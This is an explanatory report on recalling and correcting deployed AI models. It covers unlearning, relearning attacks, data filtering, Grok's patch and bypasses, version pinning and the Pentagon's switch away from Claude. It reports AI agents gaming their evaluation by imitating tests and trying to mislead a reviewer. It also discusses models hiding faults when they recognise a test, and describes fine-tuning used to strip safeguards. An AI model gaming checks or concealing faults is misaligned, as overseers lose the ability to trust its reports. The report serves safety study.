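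NTIA guards against part of this mistake by comparing a future release with models already widely released. It also warns that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another. Getting evidence in time is a harder problem. Researchers mostly study models after release, so proof that a model adds serious risk may come too late to inform the decision to release it.

### Whether platforms can enforce a withdrawal

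Companies that store and run copies of released weights for other people can remove many of those copies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that most people need either a repository such as Hugging Face or a cloud company's servers to use open-weight models, and that US law can reach both. The EU's AI Act also covers open-weight models. A ban would not stop everyone, but MacCarthy compares it to gun and copyright laws, which governments consider worthwhile even though some people evade them. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

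Which of them is right depends partly on the size of the model. NTIA expects takedown requests to work better for large or heavily used models because these tend to run in commercial data centres. A compressed model can run on a laptop without a hosting company. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to run at home, so its remaining users could keep using it even if every named host removed it.

Platforms also have to act together. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This was one platform's ban, so it doesn't show what would happen if the big repositories all refused the same files.

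Hugging Face removes models, but unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the site kept near-identical models of Joe Biden. It can also be slow to act on a disputed request. When Stability AI asked it to take down Stable Diffusion 1.5 as leaked property, Hugging Face flagged the page and waited for a formal legal demand, according to the thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*. Stability AI withdrew the request before one arrived. The UK AI Security Institute makes the more modest claim that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, which seems right.

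### Whether old models fade away

The institute also suggests that a developer can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by replacing it with a safer one. People move to newer models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old.

Other counts, however, suggest that older models stay in use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, found that American ones stayed relatively popular long after release. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a second-hand summary of Hugging Face's August report, no model from 2026 had entered the top 25 by downloads. The AI Wire also reports that models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads. Many of these are probably small tools built into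 other software, so the top 25 may be a poor measure of how quickly people abandon an old chatbot.

The people who keep using an old model are likely to be the ones a recall most needs to reach. Those who want a model for ordinary work have good reason to switch when a better one appears, but those who want it for the fault that led to its withdrawal do not. When Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model was nearly two years old and several generations behind, yet the Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. It was only lightly filtered, unlike newer versions.

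### Whether openness helps people fix faults

Open weights let outsiders study a model in ways a hosted service doesn't allow. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system nearly as capable as the best. Outsiders may therefore find faults the developer would have missed and repair them without waiting for the developer.

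Getting the repair to users is harder. Buytaert describes how Drupal's security team keeps a report of a flaw private while it prepares a fix, then publishes the fix with a warning so that website owners can upgrade before attackers exploit the flaw. Model developers could copy this procedure, but it relies on owners seeing the warning and acting on it. Gagnon and colleagues point out that someone who replaces a model must test the new one extensively and often fine-tune it again, whereas a programmer can usually tell quickly whether updated ordinary software works. An attacker can also keep the faulty version on purpose, so openness helps most with faults that users want fixed.

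### Building safeguards in before release

Since developers can't add protection to copies they no longer control, some researchers try to build it into the weights before release. A separate classifier doesn't help because anyone who downloads the model can leave it out. Training the model to refuse harmful requests isn't much better, since a little fine-tuning can reverse it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards.

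In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from a model's training data, so that it would not learn dangerous knowledge that someone could extract by stripping its safeguards. (Kyle O'Brien was not an author of *Deployment corrections*.)

The first stage of their filter searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on risky biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a classifier selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, or 8.42% of the main training data.

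They then trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words and parts of words. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general abilities showed no apparent decline.

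To imitate an attacker, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't give the filtered models any knowledge of biological threats either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

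These results don't establish a permanent safeguard. Each attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so the study provides little evidence about attackers with larger budgets. The questions tested factual knowledge related to biological weapons rather than the ability to make one. A filtered model could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

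Later studies differ on how much the filter itself contributes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In that study, removing viral proteins from the training data made biological models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their other abilities intact. Larger models were generally more affected.

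*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the *Deep Ignorance* result. It argues that keeping documents out of training doesn't limit what a model can infer from related knowledge, or how quickly it can learn the missing material. The paper also reports that changing an unfiltered model's parameterization (roughly, how its numbers encode what it does) gave it the same apparent resistance with little effort. If the paper is right, the number of steps an attack needs may reveal little about what the model lacks.

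In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further than filtering by repeatedly adjusting the model during training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical papers as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. With a model of a billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much text to restore the missing ability as with filtering alone. This result also measures resistance by the amount of fine-tuning required, so the same objection may apply.

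All these methods require the developer to know before training which knowledge will be dangerous. Casper and colleagues also conclude from existing studies that filtering can work against knowledge of a whole field of science but not against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Filtering would probably have done little about GPT-4o's flattery, which came from the way OpenAI rewarded answers.

### Licences that oblige users to update

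A developer could instead license a model on the condition that users accept corrections. Stable Diffusion came with a licence of this kind, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022). Its seventh clause required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version" and reserved the developer's right to restrict misuse remotely. However, its second clause granted everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and share the model. The developer also had no technical means of restricting a downloaded copy, so it could not exercise the remote right it had reserved.

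The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, says the drafters intended the update clause for critical failures. Some users feared the clause would force them to pay for every new version, even a worse one. A later version of the licence, OpenRAIL++-M, dropped the requirement to update.

Gagnon and colleagues propose a more limited power. Under their "Modifiable" licences, a developer could require users to move to a newer version, forbid particular uses, or revoke permission entirely. The developer would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or legal liability, apply the change to everyone, and give users time to comply. In their example, a company releases a model that analyses how people walk, meant to prevent accidents at work, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The company bans that use and gives everyone 30 days to stop. Anyone who has passed the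 model on must also pass on the notice.

The proposal conflicts with a basic principle of open-source software. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to run and change programs, doesn't consider software free if its developer can revoke the licence from someone who has done nothing wrong. The law is also uncertain. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licence terms can govern weights, because weights are learned numbers rather than code that someone wrote.

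Even a valid licence needs someone to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Gagnon and colleagues would rely mainly on notices, perhaps sent through a mailing list that users must join, and on the software companies already use to check their licences. Those methods could reach a business or a commercial host with a reputation to protect, but they would do little about an anonymous user with a copy on a private machine.

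## Whether a fix removes the fault

A correction can suppress a fault without removing it from the model, or cover only some of the ways the fault appears. Developers rarely publish a figure for how well a correction works. Anthropic published one for the Fable 5 classifier, but only for the technique Amazon had reported.

### Patches around the model and changes to its weights

Suppose a developer wants to stop its chatbot telling people to give up prescribed medicines. It can add an instruction against such advice, or train a classifier to block it. Both patches leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model can still give the advice whenever a user's wording gets past them. Anyone who runs the weights without the patch also gets the original fault. However, the developer can quickly add these patches, and quickly remove them if they cause trouble.

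The developer can also change the model's weights. Further training adjusts them using examples of good answers, or pairs of better and worse ones, to make good answers more likely. Editing corrects something smaller, such as one wrong fact about a drug, by changing only the weights that seem to produce it. Unlearning tries to remove what the model learned from particular material.

| Patch | What changes | What stays in the model | How the fault can return | What the patch may break |
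| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Text that accompanies each request | All the weights | Prompts that get around the text, or products that omit it | Harmless answers on the same subject |
| Classifier | A separate filter | All the weights | Wording the filter misses, or use of the model without it | Harmless requests that look harmful |
| Further training | Many weights, usually by small amounts | Often the old tendency in a weaker form | Unusual prompts, or later training for another purpose | Other abilities or safeguards |
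| Editing | Selected weights | Related facts that imply the old answer | Questions that approach the fact from another direction | Neighbouring facts |
| Unlearning | Weights that affect the unwanted material | Often much of the knowledge | Brief further training, and sometimes prompts alone | General ability |

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of adapting a trained model. It includes prompts, because they change the context in which the model works, but excludes filters on the model's answers. For judging a correction, it is probably more useful to separate fixes that change the weights from those that don't, since the weights are what someone gets by downloading the model.

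### What unlearning aims for

A developer might want a model to forget private records, copyrighted books or dangerous biology. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of success. It divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the unwanted material, and a retain set, which holds everything else. After unlearning, the model should behave like one trained on the retain set alone.

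The sure way to get such a model is to retrain it from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large language model costs far too much to repeat for every removal request. The developer must also find every document from which the model could learn the unwanted material, which *Deep Ignorance* tried to do by filtering the data before training.

Developers therefore use approximate methods. Most of these fine-tune the finished model on the forget set, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors in predicting text. Gradient ascent reverses this for the unwanted material, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. Since this can easily damage everything else the model knows, developers often add a second term to protect the retain set. Training then minimises:

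**λ × (error on the retain set) − (error on the forget set)**

A larger λ protects the rest of the model's knowledge but weakens the unlearning. Another method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), penalises the model for answers that agree with the forget set. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when the unwanted subject comes up.

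These methods train the model to stop producing certain answers, but none of them checks that the information behind those answers is gone. A model can stop giving an answer and still retain the information.

### Testing whether the knowledge has gone

Researchers use a relearning test to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model. They briefly train the model again, using far less material than it would need to learn the subject from nothing, and then repeat the questions. A quick return to the old score suggests that the model never lost the knowledge. The test also imitates what people can do to a deployed model, since anyone with the weights can train it further, and some hosted services let customers do so.

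The early results were discouraging. A 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues, described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training. Both mostly obscured the knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a review, also found that existing methods tended to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

Xu and colleagues examined this in more detail with Yi-6B, a model with about 6 billion weights. They made it unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code in a long series of requests, then retrained it briefly. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after retraining for three of their treatments. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

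| Treatment | Forget set: after unlearning | Forget set: after retraining | Retain set: after unlearning | Retain set: after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate gradient ascent | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Aggressive gradient ascent | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Selective method, retrained on unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

After moderate gradient ascent, the model seemed to have forgotten almost everything, including the material it was supposed to keep (the retain set). When the researchers retrained it on the forget set, its accuracy on that set recovered, but it might have learned the material again. Its accuracy on the retain set also recovered almost completely, although the retraining did not include that set. This is much easier to explain if the unlearning had suppressed the model's knowledge rather than erased it.

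Aggressive gradient ascent removed the knowledge permanently but ruined the model. The selective method, which updates only the most influential weights, came closest to what a developer would want, but the model's score on the retain set fell by 14 points and it still answered over a quarter of the forget-set questions correctly. The test was also easier, because the researchers retrained this model only on unrelated text or part of the retain set. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

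Later studies used questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity from a benchmark called WMDP. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points of accuracy when researchers retrained it after unlearning with RMU, and 30 points after unlearning with a variant of RMU. Some of the other unlearned versions regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed. Developers therefore need to check that a model still works before treating resistance to relearning as a success.

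There has been some progress in making unlearning harder to reverse. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), Zephyr-7B answered 26% of the biology questions correctly after unlearning with NPO, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Brief relearning raised this to 51%, and relearning on a larger set of examples raised it to 63%. With a method designed to resist relearning, the model reached only 36% after relearning on the larger set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another such method, but warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee, because its tests don't cover every way of recovering knowledge.

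Prompts can also recover knowledge that a fix was supposed to erase. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods on three models and recovered much of the supposedly erased knowledge without changing the weights. The methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to severely damage the model's general performance. For hosted models, recovery through prompts is a more serious problem than recovery through retraining, because users usually can't retrain these models but can write any prompt.

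Researchers disagree about how easily someone could undo unlearning by accident. The 2024 study restored most of the hazardous abilities by training on unrelated examples. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studied methods related to RMU, found that unrelated examples did not restore the knowledge, although retraining on biology also restored knowledge of cybersecurity. The result may well depend on the unlearning method. If unrelated training is enough, a company that fine-tunes a corrected model for its own customer service could restore the fault without knowing it.

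A model may also get the unwanted material from somewhere other than its weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone can't establish that the material is gone from a larger system, which might still keep it in a stored memory or a searchable database.

### The strongest evidence that training can fix known faults

Changing how a model behaves is often easier than removing what it knows. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced all ten of the faults they worked on. The current version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

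The ten faults included sycophancy, deception, made-up claims, privacy violations and obedience to jailbreaks. For each, the researchers chose an open-weight model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results. Each trial was limited to about half an hour of training on one data-centre chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

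Chen and colleagues measured success by how far a method moved the model towards a perfect score:

**share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)**

Suppose a model behaves safely in 60% of test cases before training and 90% afterwards. It has gained 30 of a possible 40 percentage points, or 75%. If the test only counts failures, this share equals efficacy, because failures fell by three-quarters.

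The agents had to improve scores on three to five tests for each fault. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests but only 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. All ten faults became less common, but about three-quarters of the measured gap remained for the fault that improved least. Sycophancy seems to have been one of the harder faults to fix. In two runs that the researchers used as baselines for other comparisons, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. In the tests, sycophancy meant giving in to a user's stated belief, which is narrower than the flattery that led OpenAI to roll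 back GPT-4o.

The improvements carried over to a test the agents never saw, where the leading method for each fault beat the original model every time. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost all simulated conversations run with Petri, an auditing tool. But when the agents worked on only one test, the result did not generalise, so a developer would need several good tests of a fault before relying on this approach.

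The agents' speed may be the most useful finding for correcting deployed models. On the seven faults for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair contest, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but no chance to test and revise their ideas.

Tests of college-level knowledge, mathematics and following instructions checked for side effects. A method failed if the modified model scored clearly below the original, allowing for statistical uncertainty. This check could miss small losses and damage to untested abilities. The main experiments also treated each fault separately, although fixing one can make another worse.

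In a final experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training, this time addressing all ten faults together. The researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that it was being tested. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the model was still in development, so the experiment doesn't show how a repair would affect customers who already relied on it.

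The agents sometimes tried to improve the score without improving the model. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. Usually an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents built training data to imitate the test or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. A future agent that hid its intentions better might get a fake repair accepted.

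None of this shows that the agents could fix an unknown fault, because each began with a briefing that named the fault and the tests for it. Chen and colleagues say that without a test the agents have nothing to improve against, and they suggest research into forecasting new faults and turning a few examples of a fault into a realistic test. A system like this might have helped OpenAI repair GPT-4o's flattery, but only after users had complained about it.

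### Grok's image editing

Outsiders can sometimes check a patch, as they did with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It left the separate Grok app open to everyone, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

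On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the measures applied to all users, paying or not. X also said it would block people from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

The announcement did not mention the standalone app. Within days, Guardian reporters found that the app would still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them undressing, and that they could post the results on X (Diciu, *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images*). Journalists at The Verge found that Grok refused some obvious requests but gave much the same result when they were reworded (The Hans India, *X Curbs Grok’s Bikini Edits on Real People*).

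Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) provides the best numbers. Nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to NDTV's reprint of the full article, *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January.

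Reuters could not tell whether the drop reflected a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If the two sets of requests were comparable, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. Reuters also had no matching figures from before the announcement, so its tests measured how much of the fault remained but not how much the patch had removed. Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the same flood of images. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request the reporters tried, so a much better result was possible.

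Other outside evidence is harder to interpret. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that most of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. But xAI's rules allowed some nudity of imaginary adults, so this finding doesn't show how often the patch failed. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of real women on Grok's website. Some of them may have been older than the patch. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen proof that the new limits worked.

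The British media regulator Ofcom said in October 2026 that the company, now called SpaceXAI, had also restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in the standalone service after talks with Ofcom in January. The company later added limits on pornography for UK users. Ofcom said it would keep monitoring these restrictions, but its statement included no test results.

### How efficacy depends on the fault

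A patch is most likely to work when the developer can say exactly what the model should stop doing and collect varied examples of it. The developer can then repair the model, test it on examples it hasn't seen, and let outsiders repeat the test. But a fault may be broader than it looks. The fault in Grok was that it would sexualise real people without their consent, and blocking requests for bikinis covers only one of the many ways users could ask for that.

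It is harder to agree on what counts as success for broader faults, such as flattery. A model can flatter users through praise, agreement or encouragement, and the right amount of each depends on the conversation. A developer may bring its test results most of the way to the target and still leave users with a model that flatters them in ways the tests don't measure.

If a model deliberately conceals a fault, the measured efficacy of a fix could be meaningless. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will score better even if its behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Further training might even worsen the problem by teaching the model to recognise tests more reliably, which is one reason to reject methods that increase this awareness, as Chen and colleagues did with their larger models. Their success against deception doesn't show whether a fix removes concealed faults, because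 their tests measured whether a model under pressure would state something it knew to be false, which the researchers already knew to look for.

A developer that suspects concealment would therefore be unwise to rely on a patch. Withdrawing the model is safer because it works even if nobody understands the fault, as long as the replacement doesn't have the same fault and customers can switch to it.

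## Replacing a model built into products and workflows

When a developer withdraws a faulty model, its customers have to do much of the remaining work. A pharmacy whose help desk uses a hosted model can switch to another in a minute by changing one name in its software. It then has to check whether the help desk still answers patients correctly and fix anything the change has broken.

### What builds up around a model

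The pharmacy's staff will have written the help desk's instructions by trial and error, adding a sentence whenever the old model did something they didn't want. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions. The surrounding software also needs answers in a fixed format so that it can copy a drug's name and dose into a patient's record, and an extra line of text may make that step fail. If the model works as an agent, carrying out several steps by itself, it must also send requests to the stock database or the appointment system in exactly the form those systems accept.

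In *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, Nagvekar (2026) advises customers of Foundry, Microsoft's service for running models from many developers, to retest all of this when the model changes. They should also check the new model's speed and how much text it processes, which affects the bill. Nagvekar distinguishes the model's version from the version of the API, the rules by which a customer's software sends requests and reads answers. Changing both at once carries the most risk.

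Switching to a new model can also require changes to the requests sent to it. A request can set a "temperature", a number that controls how much a model's answers vary. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets this number to anything but its default. If a customer switches from an older Claude model by changing only the model name, every request may therefore fail.

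Staff also have to adjust to a new model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that people who use a model for months learn which prompts it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. She worried that this bias would be slightly worse just after a change of model, when staff may still be checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. A replacement that is more accurate on average could therefore still do more harm than the old model for the first few weeks.

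Switching to another company's model also requires a new contract. An organisation with strict security rules must then certify the new system by reviewing it and formally approving it for a particular network.

The technical switch is quick by comparison. Microsoft can move a customer's reserved computing capacity from one model to another in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting service. But it aims to make the replacement available for testing about 90 days before the old model retires, which suggests roughly how long it expects customers to need. Nagvekar recommends that customers first run the new model on a fixed set of test questions, then send it a small share of real requests while the old model handles the rest.

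### Version pinning and retirement dates

A model's name can refer to one fixed version or to whichever version the provider currently offers. In Google's Gemini service, gemini-3.5-flash is a specific model that usually doesn't change, while gemini-flash-latest switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Using the fixed name is called pinning the version.

Pinning lasts only until the provider retires that version. The main providers published these terms in 2026:

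| Provider | Ordinary notice | Shorter notice | Customers who do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants and image models | As little as 2 weeks for previews; faster for safety or compliance | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None listed | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Usually an 18-month life, fixed at launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before the end | 30 days for previews; emergency retirement for security or compliance | Many move to the replacement automatically; others lose service |
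| Google (cloud service) | Date announced once the next stable version is out | None listed | Requests fail |

A provider can give less notice than its stated minimum. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January 2027. This three-month notice was half its stated minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI did not explain the difference in the notice. Anthropic stays close to its minimum. It announced on 5 June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and did so on 5 August.

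Customers who miss a model's retirement date may discover it when their products stop working. Make is a company whose customers connect different programs into automated workflows. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, it warned them that any workflow using either of two earlier Claude models would fail after that date.

Microsoft lets many customers choose in advance how to handle new model versions. They can move to each new default version, move only when their current version retires, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case their product stops working when the version retires. An automatic upgrade can be a big change. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from its service on 31 March 2026, it moved standard customers to GPT-5.1, a model from a later generation.

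A retired model may also remain available through another company or a special contract. Anthropic stopped serving Claude 3 Haiku on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. OpenAI offers some developers dedicated capacity that lets them keep using a model after its official shutdown. These arrangements help customers who need more time, but if the model is faulty, its developer has to make sure that access through every partner and special contract ends too.

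### How pinning keeps faults in use

Pinning a model version protects customers from changes they haven't tested. If the developer releases a new version that flatters users or makes up drug doses, customers who pinned the old one are unaffected. But if the old version is faulty, pinning keeps the faulty version in use.

A longer notice period allows more use of a faulty version. If customers leave the version at an even pace, it gets, on average, half its former use until it is retired. Sixty days' notice therefore allows as much faulty use as one more month at the full rate, and six months' notice allows as much as three more months. If everyone waits until the last day, both amounts double.

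Providers don't have to allow this much time when a model has a dangerous fault. OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to act faster, and Anthropic cut off its customers within hours in June 2026. But a short deadline leaves customers little time to test a replacement, so they may switch to a model with faults they haven't found.

Nagvekar recommends that low-risk products move automatically to each new default version, and that high-risk or regulated products move only after staff have explicitly certified it. A hospital, for example, shouldn't accept an untested model. But this means the products in which a fault could do the most harm may be the last to receive the correction. A developer can shorten the delay by changing only the faulty behaviour, which gives customers less to recheck.

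Another option is to patch the system around the pinned version with a new classifier or changed instructions. The correction then reaches every customer at once, but customers lose some of the stability they wanted from pinning and may not know why their product has started behaving differently.

### Changes that providers don't disclose

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how much providers reveal about such changes. They define a silent update as one that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users without a corresponding public disclosure. It could involve new weights, a different classifier, or a change in how the provider routes requests.

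Abraham and Bucknall cite earlier findings of drifting behaviour in deployed language models, including those in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), and of undocumented changes in performance after updates. Their own study measured disclosure, so it doesn't show how often products break when the underlying model changes.

One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to their services, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nine companies that serve their own models could earn up to 37 points across 29 questions. Seven companies that host other developers' models were rated on a separate scale. The nine providers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

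| What the provider offers customers and outsiders | Providers, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| A documented way to pin a fixed version | 5 |
| Notes on changes in an existing version's behaviour | 3 or 4 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A list of the fixed versions to which general names currently refer | 2 |
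| A way to confirm that the model in service is the one described in its safety tests | 0 |

The figure is uncertain because the paper gives four providers in its text but three in its coding. Either way, providers document new models much more reliably than changes to existing ones. Seven of the nine publish numerical results from safety tests, but outsiders can't confirm which systems now in use those results describe.

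A model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten releases. DeepSeek documented those releases, so customers could find out about the changes. The same version can also behave differently from one host to another. Unlike OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

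This makes corrections hard to verify. If a developer announces that it has patched a pinned version, customers can test the answers, but they can't inspect the classifier or confirm that the same system will be running tomorrow. Six of the nine providers also prohibit benchmarking (systematically testing and comparing models) in their terms, or restrict competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. But Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a digital fingerprint and keeps old deployments available, so a tester can confirm later that the files haven't changed.

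A low score doesn't mean that a provider has secretly changed its models. Abraham and Bucknall could see only what companies made public, and they could not check everything directly for Meta because its service was partly restricted to a waiting list.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log every change to instructions, classifiers and similar components within a fixed period. Providers would have to update their documentation after a measurable drift in behaviour, and run new safety tests after a large change in the model's abilities or in what it refuses. The pharmacy would then know when to retest its help desk, although it couldn't refuse the patch. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that providers might tune their models to the reference tests while letting other behaviour drift, and suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some of them private.

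### Models on phones and computers

Developers have less choice of model version when their app relies on a model installed on the user's phone or computer. With a hosted model, they could test a replacement and then switch all users at once. Apple's on-device model is updated with the operating system, so developers have to support both the old and new models until everyone has updated. Users whose devices can't run the newer operating system would never receive the correction this way.

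In Chrome, a corrected model doesn't have to wait for users to act, but websites can't see which version a visitor has. A site's owner who learns that one version is faulty therefore can't disable the feature for just the visitors who have that version. The owner can turn it off for everyone or send all requests to a model on a server until the update has spread. Using a server costs money and sends the user's text off the device.

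### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense spent seven months removing Anthropic's Claude models from its work. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Kahn told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It ran on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons.

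Much of this use went through Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main tool for organising intelligence, which is run by the software company Palantir. A BBC report carried in Spanish by Prensa Libre described analysts using Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then feeding the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

The removal began with a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for all lawful purposes, as it wanted, when Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran,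 and the US military used Claude in its operations there.

The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 5 March. The designation barred contractors from using Claude in military work but not in other projects, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*.

Some contractors acted at once. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reported that ten companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had pulled back from using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. These companies depended on large defence contracts and interpreted the rules strictly. The Pentagon moved more slowly. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran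 (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

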